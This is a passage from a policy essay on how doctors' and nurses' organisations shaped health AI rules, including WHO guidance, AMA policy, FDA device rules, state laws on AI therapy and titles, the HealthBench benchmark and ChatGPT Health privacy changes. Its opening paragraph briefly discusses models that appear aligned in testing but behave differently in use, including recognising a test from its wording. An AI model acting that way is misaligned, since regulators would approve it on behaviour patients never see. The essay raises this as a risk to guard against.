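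Health journals published much less about models that deceive their testers. Armitage gives one sentence, in an essay about many dangers, to systems that appear aligned in training but act differently in use. This possibility matters for medicine because clinical trials depend on a product behaving in the trial as it will on the ward. A blood-pressure tablet cannot detect that it is in a trial, but if a language model could recognise a test from its wording, a regulator might approve it based on behaviour that patients would never see. Testers could reduce this risk by using real records and by continuing to check the model after approval, as drug regulators already do for side effects.

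The journals also seldom discussed autonomous agents, mainly because the product they were reacting to in 2023 answered one prompt at a time. Their standard remedy, having a clinician check each answer before anyone acts on it, suits that kind of product. An agent that manages a clinic's inbox may take 200 small actions in a morning, such as moving appointments, renewing prescriptions and replying to patients. A nurse cannot review each action without redoing most of the work, so the clinic has to decide beforehand which actions the agent may take alone and which ones the clinic must be able to undo.

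## Rules for clinicians, hospitals and licensed care

A clinic that lets an agent renew prescriptions or answer patients must follow some rules that others set. Legislators decide who may prescribe, regulators decide which software counts as a medical device, and accreditors inspect hospitals. Health professionals have lobbied all of them about AI, and many of the rules resemble what the journals recommended. The resemblance does not show that the professions had any influence, because legislators and health professionals could have drawn the same ideas from the same news coverage.

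### A test of influence

Four questions help to separate influence from coincidence:

1. Did the professional demand come before the rule?
2. Does the rule, or the record of how it was made, cite the demand?
3. Does the wording match?
4. Would the rule probably have come anyway?

A demand cannot have caused a rule that already existed, but a rule that followed a demand may have had other causes. A citation is better evidence of influence, though a missing one means little because rules seldom cite lobbyists. Shared wording also means little when it is a phrase that nearly everyone who writes about AI uses, such as "human oversight". Whether the rule would have been made anyway is a matter of judgement, and depends on who else wanted it.

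In a July 2025 resolution on AI in nursing, the National Lieutenant Governors Association (NLGA, 2025) cites the position statement of the American Nurses Association (ANA). An earlier NLGA draft lists the ANA as the resolution's proposer, so the ANA was in effect citing itself, and the citation alone isn't clear evidence of influence. The ANA did get state officials to consider its views, but the resolution has no legal force.

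### WHO's warning and guidance

On 16 May 2023, WHO (2023) called for caution in using LLMs for health. It warned that hasty adoption of untested systems could lead health workers into error, harm patients and erode trust in AI. The risks it listed, which journals had already described, were biased training data, plausible but wrong answers, poor protection of health data, and disinformation. WHO wanted clear evidence of benefit before LLMs were widely used in routine care, including by patients on their own. It could not enforce this, and ChatGPT was already widely used.

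WHO then published fuller guidance, *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health* (2024), on large multimodal models, which can handle images or sound as well as text. According to Medical Laboratory Observer's *WHO releases AI ethics and governance guidance for large multi-modal models*, it contains over 40 recommendations to governments, companies and health care providers. UN Innovation Network's *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence for Health* summarises the advice to governments, which have the main responsibility for setting standards. WHO advises them, for example, to fund computing power and data sets that developers may use if they accept ethical conditions. WHO still lists the guidance as current, but no country has to follow it.

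The dates and wording are compatible with influence from the journals, but WHO based its 2023 warning on six ethical principles it had already published for AI in general. It also had a standing expert group on the ethics and governance of AI. *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health* (Malpani, Reis and colleagues) lists members of that group among the contributors to the 2024 guidance. WHO would therefore probably have issued something similar, though perhaps later, if no journal had written about ChatGPT.

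### What doctors' and nurses' organisations asked for

At the American Medical Association (AMA) annual meeting in June 2023, delegates combined three resolutions on LLMs into one (Robeznieks, 2023, *Educate patients about misleading AI-generated medical advice*). They directed the AMA to study LLMs, propose state and federal regulations within a year, and work with the government to protect patients from false AI-generated advice. They also supported the journals' rules on authorship. The proposal suggested that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could hold developers responsible for false medical claims, and called for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, to treat misleading AI medical advice as a deceptive business practice (Healthcare Brew, 2023, *AMA adopts proposal to protect patients*).

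A year later the delegates could not agree on a broader AI policy and postponed the decision to November, MDedge reported. The AMA has since developed a long policy, reprinted in its *Artificial Intelligence Scope of Practice* (2026). It wants national rules because it considers voluntary compliance insufficient. It says medical practices should use generative AI only if they have a policy governing it, and a physician should review anything a system writes in the physician's name. It also says developers of autonomous systems should accept liability for failures and carry insurance.

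The largest lobby for American doctors has wanted developers to be liable for some AI errors since 2019, before ChatGPT was released. The lobby was asking more of companies than the typical editorial of 2023 did. A doctor who read only the editorials might not have known about this position.

In June 2026 the delegates considered AI systems that act with little or no supervision. *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts* (Henry, 2026) reports that the AMA will press for laws requiring such systems to work at the direction of the treating physician and to have auditable evidence of safety. The Texas Medical Association's *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert* explains that the policy began with Texan doctors, who had adopted a similar position and asked their delegates to take it to the AMA. That spring the physician Roxanne Tyroch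 also proposed that the AMA draft laws to stop states from licensing AI "providers", but the delegates asked for a study of licensing instead.

Nurses' organisations have been less specific about LLMs. The American Nurses Association's *The Ethical Use of Artificial Intelligence in Nursing Practice* (2022) does not mention them, although the ANA republished it in 2025. It treats technology as an addition to a nurse's knowledge and skill, and quotes the profession's code of ethics, under which nurses are accountable for their practice "even in instances of system or technology failure". The AMA, by contrast, argues that physicians should not be liable for a tool's performance if they had no reason to doubt it. The ANA is describing an ethical duty and the AMA legal liability, but the two associations would still give a nurse and a doctor misled by the same software very different advice about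 who was at fault.

The International Council of Nurses' *The future of nursing and digital health* (2023) sets out a position on digital technology in general and mentions AI only briefly. It calls for nurses to help design, test and evaluate new products. In spring 2026, the American Nurses Association published the findings of a meeting of nursing leaders, who were worried about overreliance on AI, unclear liability and bias, and called for "nurse-led guardrails". The American Academy of Nursing's *Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* likewise states that AI should support nurses' clinical judgement rather than replace it. These statements closely match the nursing editorials, but they are demands, not evidence that anyone outside nursing changed a rule.

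National Nurses United, the largest nurses' union in the United States, has organised demonstrations at hospitals to demand a say in how employers use AI and protection for nurses who disregard its advice. This protection matters for safety because nurses who risk punishment for overruling a machine are less likely to correct its errors. The union's influence is easier to trace in a contract than in a statute, since the union negotiates and signs the contract. But a contract covers only one employer, and much of the campaign concerned older software, such as alarms that predict sepsis.

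### Accreditation of hospitals

The Joint Commission is a private body that inspects and accredits American hospitals. In June 2025 the Joint Commission (2025) announced a partnership with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a non-profit organisation that clinicians founded. The partners hoped to spread good practice to more than 80% of American health care organisations. Their first guidance, Joint Commission and CHAI's *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*, came out later that year and covers all health AI, including LLMs. It has seven elements:

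| Element | What a hospital should do |
|---|---|
| Governance | Name people with the right expertise to oversee AI, and keep the board informed |
| Privacy and transparency | Protect patients' data and, where appropriate, tell patients when AI affects their care |
| Data security | Encrypt data, limit access, and restrict what vendors may do with it |
| Quality monitoring | Ask vendors how they tested a tool, then keep testing it |
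| Reporting | Send anonymous reports of AI-related harm and near misses to an independent body |
| Risk and bias | Check that a tool works for the patients the hospital serves |
| Training | Teach staff how to use each tool and what its limits are |

All of this is voluntary. The Joint Commission planned to add detailed playbooks and a certificate, which would also be voluntary.

The guidance repeats some of the journals' concerns, warning that overreliance on AI could weaken human judgement and make care impersonal, as nurse educators had feared in 2023. But the frameworks that the Joint Commission lists as reviewed came from CHAI, the National Academy of Medicine, a federal standards agency and a committee of Congress, not from the AMA or the ANA. Doctors and nurses still had some influence, because many of them work for CHAI, the Academy and the hospitals that the Joint Commission surveyed.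 This influence came mostly from people who run institutions, and the resulting rule suits institutions. The Joint Commission and CHAI favour voluntary reporting partly because it avoids a "stifling regulatory burden", while the AMA opposes relying on voluntary compliance.

The guidance explicitly does not direct how companies develop AI, so hospitals have to find out whether the tools work. A university hospital with its own data scientists can do this, but a rural hospital with 25 beds probably cannot. The guidance allows the rural hospital to rely on the vendor's monitoring, which means the vendor would be checking its own product.

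### Medical device regulation

The FDA can keep a medical device off the American market, which gives it much more power than WHO or the Joint Commission. But Congress has limited which software it may regulate as a device. Under a law of 2016, software that supports clinical decisions is not a device if it meets four conditions, which FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains:

1. It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as an X-ray or a heart tracing.
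2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's notes or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or advises a health professional.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that the professional need not rely mainly on them.

An LLM that reads a patient's notes and suggests a drug to a doctor could meet all four if it shows the basis for its suggestion, but it would fail the third if it advised the patient directly.

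The fourth condition resembles the human check that the journals usually recommended. Congress wrote it about six years before ChatGPT's release, so the editorials cannot have prompted it.

The FDA has recently moved towards less regulation. Its 2022 guidance exempted only software that gave a list of options. According to Covington's *What FDA Guidance Means for the Future of Health Software* (2026), industry and policymakers objected that developers had to invent alternatives even where guidelines pointed to one best treatment. In January 2026 the FDA said it would generally not enforce device requirements against software that gives a single appropriate recommendation and meets the other conditions. Orrick's *FDA Eases Oversight for AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support Software and Wearables* (2026) adds that this covers some generative AI, if clinicians can understand and verify the logic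 and data behind it. National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026) connects the change with the Trump administration's emphasis on deregulation. Covington and National Law Review describe pressure from business and government, not from clinicians' warnings.

The objection to artificial lists was reasonable, because if a guideline recommends one antibiotic, adding two worse ones does not make a patient safer. But the exemption now depends even more on the clinician's review, and the Lahore experiment showed that clinicians who can review a recommendation do not always review it well. An LLM can also write a convincing explanation that has little to do with how it reached its answer.

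The FDA has been slower to decide how to regulate generative AI that does count as a device. Its Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, discussed the subject in November 2024 and considered mental health a year later. On 18 August 2026, the FDA issued a discussion paper (FDA, 2026) that sorts products by how independently they act and how much harm a wrong output could do (Applied Clinical Trials, *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, 2026). Software that drafts a leaflet would rank low on both scales, and software that changes an insulin dose by itself would rank high on both. Products for patients might need stricter controls, because patients are less able to recognise errors.

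The professions' demands came before the FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, and the paper's content matches them. The AMA has asked since 2019 for oversight based on the risk of harm and the level of automation, and many writers in the journals were more worried about LLMs used by laypeople. But regulators commonly sort devices by risk, and the FDA would have needed some scheme of this kind for generative AI whatever doctors thought. The paper is also far from being a rule, since it describes itself as neither draft nor final guidance and as proposing no change of policy. MedTech Dive reported that no device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way.

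The paper gave the professions a chance to influence what the FDA does next. The agency received more than 500 comments with conflicting advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that organisations of health care providers asked the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of their devices, arguing that the companies are best placed to evaluate them. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation that includes device makers and AI developers, warned in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) that a badly calibrated framework could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment.

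### Titles, therapy and prescriptions

Some American states have reserved words or services for licensed humans. California's law AB 489, in force since January 2026, forbids companies from designing or advertising AI in a way that implies a licensed person is providing care. For instance, a chatbot may not be presented as a doctor. Oregon has reserved the title of nurse for humans.

California is the clearest case of professional influence. The California Medical Association and SEIU California, a union that represents many health workers, sponsored the bill, so the public record shows who asked for the law before it passed. It might have passed without them, because people without a licence were already forbidden to use such titles and extending the ban to software was a small step.

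In an April 2026 letter, the AMA asked Congress to bar companies from presenting chatbots as licensed clinicians and to limit the use of chatbots to diagnose or treat mental illness, according to Medical Economics' *AMA presses Congress for guardrails on AI chatbots* (2026). States had acted earlier, and California's law had already taken effect.

Illinois went further than California in August 2025 with its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, which bars anyone from offering therapy to the public through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapists may use AI for administrative work and, if the client agrees in writing, to help with recorded sessions. They may not let it conduct therapeutic conversations or make treatment decisions on its own. The state can fine offenders up to $10,000 for each violation.

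The Illinois chapter of the National Association of Social Workers supported the bill, and earlier in 2025 the American Psychological Association had urged the FTC to act on chatbots that pose as therapists. Bereaved families were also suing chatbot companies over the suicides of young users, which gave legislators cause for alarm regardless of what the professions said. The professions probably had more influence on the form of the law, which protects licensed therapy, than on the decision to pass one.

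The Illinois law stops a company from selling an AI therapist in the state, but it does little for a student who tells a general chatbot every night that life is hopeless, because the chatbot's maker never called it therapy. Most of the harms that psychiatrists described in 2025 came from general chatbots.

Utah has moved in the opposite direction. In a pilot project, the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy authorised a company called Doctronic to let AI renew prescriptions independently. A bill in Congress, H.R. 238, would explore letting FDA-approved AI prescribe drugs, and the Cicero Institute, a Texan policy organisation, has drafted a model state law for autonomous AI providers. After the June meeting, the AMA's chief executive, John Whyte, wrote about the Utah trial in *The Salt Lake Tribune* and called for rigorous evaluation and meaningful oversight of such systems. The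 trial already had official approval, so the profession could at most hope to change how the state ran it.

In 2022, before ChatGPT was released, China's National Health Commission issued rules for online medical care that forbid what Utah is now trying. The rules bar AI from standing in for a doctor in treating patients and prohibit automatically generated prescriptions. The Chinese government had its own reasons to control a fast-growing market in online consultations, where a company could earn money from both the prescription and the drug. Later warnings about ChatGPT cannot explain these rules, so a state can require human doctors without any campaign about LLMs.

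### Patient records and public chatbots

Privacy was among the earliest practical warnings. In 2023, several nursing editorials mentioned leaks of patients' information, and WHO pointed out that LLMs might not protect the health data that users type into them. If a doctor pastes a patient's notes into a free chatbot to draft a referral letter, the notes go to a company that has no agreement with the hospital. The company may keep them or use them to train a later model.

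In the United States this may break the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), a 1996 law. The 2023 warnings concerned this existing law and did not lead to a new one. A hospital that gives identifiable records to an outside company normally needs a business associate agreement, a contract that binds the company to protect them. The Joint Commission and CHAI tell hospitals to have these agreements in place and to share no more data than the task requires. The AMA also says that generative AI should comply with HIPAA.

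A record can identify a patient even without a name. HIPAA stops applying only if the hospital has properly de-identified the record, either by removing a fixed list of identifiers, which includes most dates and addresses, or by having an expert confirm that the risk of identification is very small. Many neighbors could identify "a 43-year-old firefighter from a village of 300 people, admitted on 6 March". Joint Commission and CHAI therefore want hospitals to prohibit vendors from re-identifying patients and to keep the right to audit those vendors.

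The usual remedy is for the hospital to approve a system by signing a contract with a supplier, connecting the LLM to its own records, limiting who can see them, and telling staff to use nothing else. In April 2025, NHS England issued guidance of this kind on software that drafts notes from the audio of consultations. NHS England expects NHS organisations to assess the risks to data protection and clinical safety before they use a product, and it considers software that summarises the conversation likely to be a medical device.

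An approved system protects privacy better than a public chatbot, but it creates a new target for thieves. Someone who breaks into a hospital's system might find every patient's file, rather than the 20 letters they might find in one doctor's chatbot account. Approval also doesn't guarantee that the drafts are correct. The rules protect a record only while a hospital or another organisation covered by the law is responsible for it. HIPAA generally does not apply when patients upload their own test results to a consumer chatbot, because neither the patient nor the company is providing the kind of service it covers.

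The professions' own policy is less strict than might be expected about what companies do with users' text. The AMA says developers should use data and prompts "primarily" to improve the tool rather than to raise its market value, though a patient might prefer that developers not use them at all.

### Whether clinicians follow the rules

By 2026, 81% of American physicians used AI in their work, about twice the share in 2023, according to an AMA survey reported in JUCM. The cautious tone of the early editorials did not keep doctors away from AI. The survey figure is much weaker evidence of whether they follow local rules, because it includes doctors who use only their hospital's approved system, those who paste notes into a chatbot on their own phone, and those whose employer has no AI policy.

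Compliance is hard to measure because surveys and audits can both miss violations. Doctors who break a rule have a reason not to admit it, even in an anonymous survey. Hospitals can audit who opened a record, as Joint Commission and CHAI advise, but the log will not show whether someone then photographed the screen or retyped the notes at home. Researchers could measure compliance more accurately by asking doctors separately whether their employer has a policy, whether they know what is in it, and which tools they used in the past week.

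Authors seldom disclose AI use to medical journals, which is a reason to doubt that clinicians will obey hospital bans on chatbots. Hospitals have more power over staff than journals have over authors, since they can block websites and dismiss people, but they also ask for more. Ticking a disclosure box takes an author a minute, whereas a doctor who gives up a convenient chatbot may lose an hour a day. A hospital that bans public chatbots without offering something nearly as good should expect some staff to ignore the ban.

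Training is also a weak point. In June 2026 the AMA's delegates resolved only that training was "highly recommended" before a physician uses AI in medical records. Their reason, that AI-written notes can contain errors that interfere with care, seems to justify a requirement.

### Safety or territory

Critics can reply that the professions were protecting their own work from competition. A rule that only licensed humans may prescribe or give therapy protects patients from bad software, but also protects licence holders' income. Doctors have long opposed letting nurse practitioners and pharmacists do more, and AI is in some ways another competitor.

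The AMA's wording partly supports this objection. Its policy requires a "qualified human" to intervene in clinical decisions that AI influences, and defines this as a licensed physician able to provide the same service without AI. The FDA's guidance on decision support includes nurses, pharmacists, psychologists and many others among the health professionals who can review a recommendation. Pharmacists are often at least as good as doctors at spotting dangerous drug combinations, so it is hard to see how the AMA's narrower definition makes patients safer. The AMA also wants AI to support "physician-led" teams, a position it also takes in disputes unrelated to AI.

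But a self-interested demand can still be right. Licensed clinicians have passed examinations, carry insurance and can lose their livelihoods for negligence. A patient harmed by an unlicensed system may be able to complain only to a company whose terms of use disclaim medical advice. Opponents of the professions have interests too, since Doctronic and the Chamber of Commerce's members would profit from looser rules. Self-interest is therefore about equally good a reason to doubt either side, and it is better to judge the rules by what happens to patients.

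Suppose, for example, that 10,000 people need to renew their blood pressure tablets (all the numbers here are invented). If only doctors may renew them, 600 people run out for a month because they cannot get an appointment. If AI may do it, only 100 run out, but the system also renews 40 prescriptions that a doctor would have stopped, perhaps because the patient's kidneys were failing. AI prevents 500 gaps in treatment and causes 40 bad renewals, so it does more good than harm unless a bad renewal is on average more than 12.5 times as harmful as a month without tablets. A bad renewal might be that harmful for some drugs, but almost certainly not for others.

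The AMA's position in 2026 lies somewhere between caring only about safety, which would mean accepting AI prescription renewals for the drugs where the results were good, and caring only about professional territory, which would mean opposing the Utah trial whatever it found. The AMA asks for auditable evidence of safety and has agreed to study licensing, so it could still change its position. But it also requires that the tool work at the direction of the treating physician. If the system renews prescriptions on its own, no result from Utah could satisfy that condition.

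Some of the professions' demands are hard to explain as attempts to protect their territory. Nurses would gain no business from a rule against punishing staff who overrule a machine. Making developers liable would spare doctors some lawsuits, but it would also give the companies a reason to test their products on real patients, and researchers with no stake in medical fees have recommended such testing. *Should FDA Require Clinical Licensure* (2026), a Medscape article on licensing AI, predicts that safeguards for medical AI will accumulate piecemeal, some through malpractice suits. If so, judges and insurers may decide how to divide responsibility between doctors and developers before any legislature does.

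## What AI companies changed in their products

Rules about professional titles, therapy and prescriptions hardly affect the general chatbots that most patients consult on their own. The companies that make them decide how the chatbots answer, what happens to the conversations, and when to release new features. Health professionals have tried to influence those decisions by criticising the products in journals, advising the companies, and supporting pressure from courts and regulators. Advising the companies has had the most visible effect, but mainly on how the chatbots answer.

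### Criticism in journals

The evidence that journal articles influenced AI companies' product changes, rather than merely coinciding with them, is weak. ChatGPT wrote all the health disinformation that Menz and colleagues requested in 2023 and none of what the same group requested in 2025. This change followed the group's demand and matched it, but OpenAI never replied to the group's report and had other reasons to stop ChatGPT from writing propaganda against vaccines.

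In February 2026, *Nature Medicine* published a study in which ChatGPT Health underestimated how urgent some emergencies were. In July, OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) reported "meaningful gains" in how well a newer model, GPT-5.5 Instant, recognised the need for urgent care. OpenAI credited its work with physicians and did not mention the study. It had been testing its models on emergencies since 2025, so it might have made the same improvement without the study.

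AI companies' models gave medical disclaimers less often in 2025 than in 2022, although editorial writers in the journals had been asking for more caution. Sonali Sharma and colleagues tested successive generations of models on medical questions and images, and searched the answers for statements such as "I am not a doctor". They reported in a 2025 paper that 26.3% of language models' answers contained a disclaimer in 2022 and fewer than 1% in 2025.

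The loss of standard disclaimers may matter less than it appears from the figures. These disclaimers don't tell patients what to do, and a model can drop them while still giving specific advice such as "see a doctor today if the rash spreads." A general disclaimer also did little to protect readers in the misinformation experiments. But a reader who has never seen a warning has less reason to check a fluent answer, and the companies removed the warnings before anyone had shown that patients could do without them.

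### How HealthBench scores an answer

The best-documented work by clinicians for an AI company is their work on HealthBench, a test that OpenAI released in May 2025. According to HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025), OpenAI built it with 262 physicians who practised in 60 countries. It contains 5,000 realistic health conversations, each with its own list of criteria for a good reply.

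Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) explain in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* that physicians write the HealthBench criteria and give each one between −10 and +10 points. The chatbot writes a reply, and a second model, GPT-4.1, decides whether the reply meets each criterion. According to Dixit and Hosseini (2026) in *Are We Grading Properly?*, HealthBench Professional, a later version based on clinicians' questions, scores a reply by adding up the points for the criteria it meets and dividing by the highest total it could have earned.

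Suppose a woman writes that her 70-year-old father has had a tight chest for an hour. The criteria and points here are invented.

| Criterion | Points | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells her to call an ambulance now | +10 | Yes | No |
| Tells her not to drive him to hospital herself | +4 | Yes | No |
| Asks about breathlessness, sweating or arm pain | +4 | No | Yes |
| Uses plain language | +2 | Yes | Yes |
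| Suggests waiting to see whether the pain passes | −8 | No | Yes |
| **Score** | | 16/20 = 80% | −2/20 = −10% |

The highest possible total is 20, for a reply that earns all the positive points and none of the negative ones. Reply B gains points for asking a sensible question in plain language but loses more for its advice to wait. The method's main advantage is that it can make this distinction, which a multiple-choice exam could not.

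*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that GPT-4.1, when grading replies, agreed with physicians about as often as physicians agreed with one another. *MeditronFO* (2026), which describes a project to build medical language models, reports results for a different grader, Gemma-4-31B. On a measure of agreement with physicians' verdicts where 1 is perfect, Gemma scored 0.698 and physicians scored 0.672. But Gemma was more lenient than GPT-4.1 on some kinds of criteria, so a score from one grader cannot be compared with a score from another.

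However, agreement between physicians is a low standard to match. Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 physician judgements and found that physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases about whether a reply met a criterion. Differences in how strict individual physicians were explained very little of this. Disagreement was more than twice as likely when the conversation lacked important context or was ambiguously worded, but no more likely when the medicine itself was uncertain. Test writers could therefore remove a small part of the disagreement by supplying the missing details, but most of it depended on the particular case and could not be predicted from anything the study measured.

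### What the score misses

If reply A also told the father to chew an aspirin, but gave the dose as 3,000 mg instead of 300 mg, it would still score 80% because no criterion mentions aspirin.

*When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how often this happens. The researchers took model answers to 500 HealthBench questions and had another model plant a single error in a copy of each, such as a wrong dose, a missed drug interaction or an invented study. Twelve reviewers, mostly doctors and medical students, examined a sample and judged in 80% of their reviews that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment. The researchers then scored each original and its damaged copy against the same criteria.

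The most common result was a tie. If a tie counts as half a win, the original beat its damaged copy 59.9% of the time on HealthBench, where chance would be 50%. The result on HealthBench Professional was close to chance, probably because it has about two criteria per question, while HealthBench has more than eleven. Wrong doses and thresholds were among the errors the scores missed most often, although the reviewers agreed strongly that these could change a patient's care. The errors were planted and may differ from those that models make unprompted, but the experiment shows that a response can score highly and still contain a dangerous mistake.

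In July 2026, OpenAI cited HealthBench Professional as evidence that every GPT-5.6 model was better on health than GPT-5.5. The models may well have been better at what physicians had thought to ask for, but the test was a poor measure of whether they made fewer mistakes that nobody had anticipated.

Farrow and colleagues tried a partial remedy in which a model splits an answer into separate claims and searches for evidence on each. Among 380 pairs that had tied, the model picked out the planted error as a claim to check 88.7% of the time, and it flagged 87.5% of the errors it picked out as unsupported. It also flagged claims in 55.3% of the original answers, and a doctor would have to review those flags to determine how many were false alarms.

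The wording of the criteria affects the score too. Some require only "at least one of the following", so a reply that meets one of three items scores as well as one that meets all three. When Dixit and Hosseini split such criteria into separate items, scores on the affected conversations fell by up to 15.9 percentage points, but the ranking of the six models they compared did not change. The test is therefore better for comparing models than for judging whether any of them is good enough. However, the physicians who wrote the criteria may have meant "at least one" literally, in which case the original scores were right.

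*GAPS* (2025), which proposes a competing test, objects that physicians chose HealthBench's criteria and point values by hand, without formally tying them to the strength of the medical evidence. This criticism is fair for criteria about drug treatment, but it applies less to criteria such as asking a frightened person what else is wrong, where experience may be the best guide.

An average can also hide rare failures. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) notes that leading models doubled their average HealthBench score within a year, while performance fell by a third in the worst case. Those models are now out of date, but the distinction still matters because a patient gets a single reply, which may be much worse than the average.

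HealthBench grades a chatbot's answers but doesn't measure how patients use them. In the experiment by Bean and colleagues, the models often named the right condition to people who then failed to use the information. HealthBench also has no pass mark. The model that Farrow and colleagues used for their original answers scored 61%, and the physicians' criteria don't specify whether that is enough for release, so the company decides.

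### Advice on mental distress

On 27 October 2025 OpenAI announced that, with help from more than 170 mental health experts, it had updated ChatGPT's default model to better recognise distress, calm the conversation and direct people to professional care. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), the update reduced replies that fell short of the company's desired behaviour by 65% to 80%.

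That is a large effect, and it reached more people than any training course for clinicians could. The figure is relative, so if 10 in every 100 replies had fallen short before the change, between 2 and 3.5 still would afterwards. OpenAI defined what counted as falling short, made the change and measured the result, so the figure needs outside confirmation.

Bentley and colleagues (2026), who developed an open test of chatbots' responses to suicide risk, cite OpenAI's estimate that about 1.2 million people a week tell ChatGPT about a suicide plan or intent. Even if only 3% of them got a poor reply, a rate chosen here for illustration, that would be 36,000 people a week.

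*AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (Axios, 2026) reported on an outside test by the company Mpathic, for which 50 licensed clinicians designed 300 role plays about suicide, each 10 to 15 turns long. Six major models generally handled explicit risk better than ambiguous cases, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best combined result for safety and helpfulness. A second test covered eating disorders, including users who described their symptoms as discipline or fitness. Mpathic did not compare models before and after the companies' changes, and newer models have since replaced those it tested, so the results cannot confirm OpenAI's percentages. They do suggest that companies had largely fixed their handling of explicit cases, which are easier to write criteria for.

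Clinicians have since helped to write harder tests. MentalHealthBench, which shares several authors with HealthBench Professional, has 1,215 conversations in eleven languages and 5,262 criteria written by experts. Dixit and Hosseini report that 39% of the criteria deduct points. Deductions suit the subject because one sentence agreeing with a suicidal person's hopelessness can do more harm than leaving out a helpline number.

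### ChatGPT Health

OpenAI began offering ChatGPT Health to a small group of users on 7 January 2026. It lets people connect their medical records and apps such as Apple Health, so that ChatGPT can explain a test result in light of earlier ones. OpenAI said in *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) that more than 260 physicians had worked on the product over two years and had given feedback on the model's output more than 600,000 times. Their advice influenced how strongly the model urges people to see a clinician, and how it simplifies an explanation without distorting it. OpenAI used HealthBench to evaluate the model.

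These numbers measure how much work physicians did, not how much power they had over the product's release. If a physician rates a reply as too casual about chest pain, the developers can train the model to be more urgent. A rating form is poorly suited to the objection that nobody should release the product before a trial with real patients. OpenAI's announcements describe physicians writing criteria, giving feedback and testing the product before release, but none describes physicians having a vote on whether to release it.

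Demand gave OpenAI a strong reason to go ahead with the launch. It estimated in January that more than 230 million people asked ChatGPT about health or wellness every week, and by July its estimate was over 300 million. A defender of the launch could reasonably argue that these people were already pasting in their test results, and that a product with access to the whole record would give them better answers. Axios' *OpenAI's ChatGPT Health tools spark safety debate* (2026) reported both people's wish for more personal help and concerns about safety and privacy.

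OpenAI loosened the product's protections during the year.

| | January 2026 | July 2026 | Late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where ChatGPT can use connected records | In a separate Health space | In any chat | In any chat |
| Permission | Automatic within that space | ChatGPT asks first by default | By default, "low-risk actions" need no request |
| Training on chats that use the records | No | No, whatever the user's settings | Yes, unless the user has turned it off |

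OpenAI gave a sensible reason for the first change. People who had the separate space still held more than 70% of their health conversations outside it, because people think of a food allergy while planning dinner and don't open another part of the app to mention it. But the separate space had also kept health information out of other chats, which OpenAI had presented as a privacy protection six months earlier.

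OpenAI reversed its position on training more clearly. In July, it promised not to train its main models on connected records or on conversations that used them, "regardless of the model-training setting you choose". A version of its help page from September or later repeated the promise. Under OpenAI's *Health Privacy Notice* (2026), updated on 19 November, the promise covers only the synced data. OpenAI may now use conversations that refer to the data, and content derived from it, to improve its models, depending on the user's settings. The current help page confirms this and explains that users can refuse by turning off "Improve the model for everyone" under data controls.

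A conversation about a medical record can repeat what the record contains. Suppose a woman connects her records to ChatGPT and asks about her blood sugar. OpenAI does not train on the laboratory's file. But if ChatGPT replies that her long-term glucose reading has risen from 6.1% to 6.8% since March and that this may mean diabetes, the reply contains the most sensitive part of the file, and OpenAI may train on it.

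OpenAI says the purpose is to make ChatGPT a better health assistant, and the argument has some merit. Real conversations show how patients leave out symptoms and misread advice, which invented conversations capture poorly. OpenAI has also said that it trains its models not to retain personal information from chats. But it could have asked users to opt in, and instead chose a setting that they must find and turn off. Barrett (2026), in *Rogue AI agents leaked ChatGPT users' images*, reported that most major chatbots train on consumers' conversations by default.

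Sara Geoghegan, a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center, warned the day after the January launch that OpenAI was bound only by its own promises and could change its terms at any time (EPIC's *ChatGPT Health feature draws concern from privacy critics over sensitive medical data*, 2026). OpenAI changed them less than eleven months later. The early nursing editorials had also raised privacy concerns, but mostly about nurses and doctors typing patients' details into a chatbot, and less about patients sharing their own.

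### Anthropic, Google and the companies' usage policies

Clinicians were assessing Google's medical models before the journals' warnings began to accumulate. In a paper published in December 2022, Google researchers reported how clinicians had rated answers from Med-PaLM, a model for medical questions, for accuracy and possible harm. One of the researchers, Karan Singhal, later moved to OpenAI and helped create the health benchmark HealthBench. The companies needed doctors to grade medical answers, so they had reason to involve them even without the journals' urging.

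Anthropic has worked with ThroughLine, which specialises in online crisis support, on how Claude should respond to users who mention self-harm. In January 2026, within days of OpenAI's launch, Anthropic introduced Claude for Healthcare for consumers as well as hospitals. Google updated MedGemma, a medical model for developers, but did not launch a matching consumer product at that time. It may have been more cautious, or may have seen a better business in supplying other companies.

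The companies' usage policies restrict medical advice more than their products do. Since October 2025, OpenAI's policy has barred people from using its services to give tailored medical advice that requires a licence, unless a licensed professional is suitably involved. Some news reports interpreted this to mean that ChatGPT would stop answering health questions, which OpenAI denied. Ten weeks later it launched ChatGPT Health, designed to tailor answers to the user's own records. OpenAI reconciles the two by describing the product as a support for medical care that is "not intended for diagnosis or treatment", but a user who reads that her glucose reading may mean diabetes would have trouble distinguishing that from a diagnosis.

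In 2025, Anthropic's policy required businesses that used Claude to give consumers health care advice to have a qualified professional review the advice first. This made the human review that the journals recommended a contractual obligation for those businesses, but the requirement did not cover people who asked Claude directly.

### Courts and regulators

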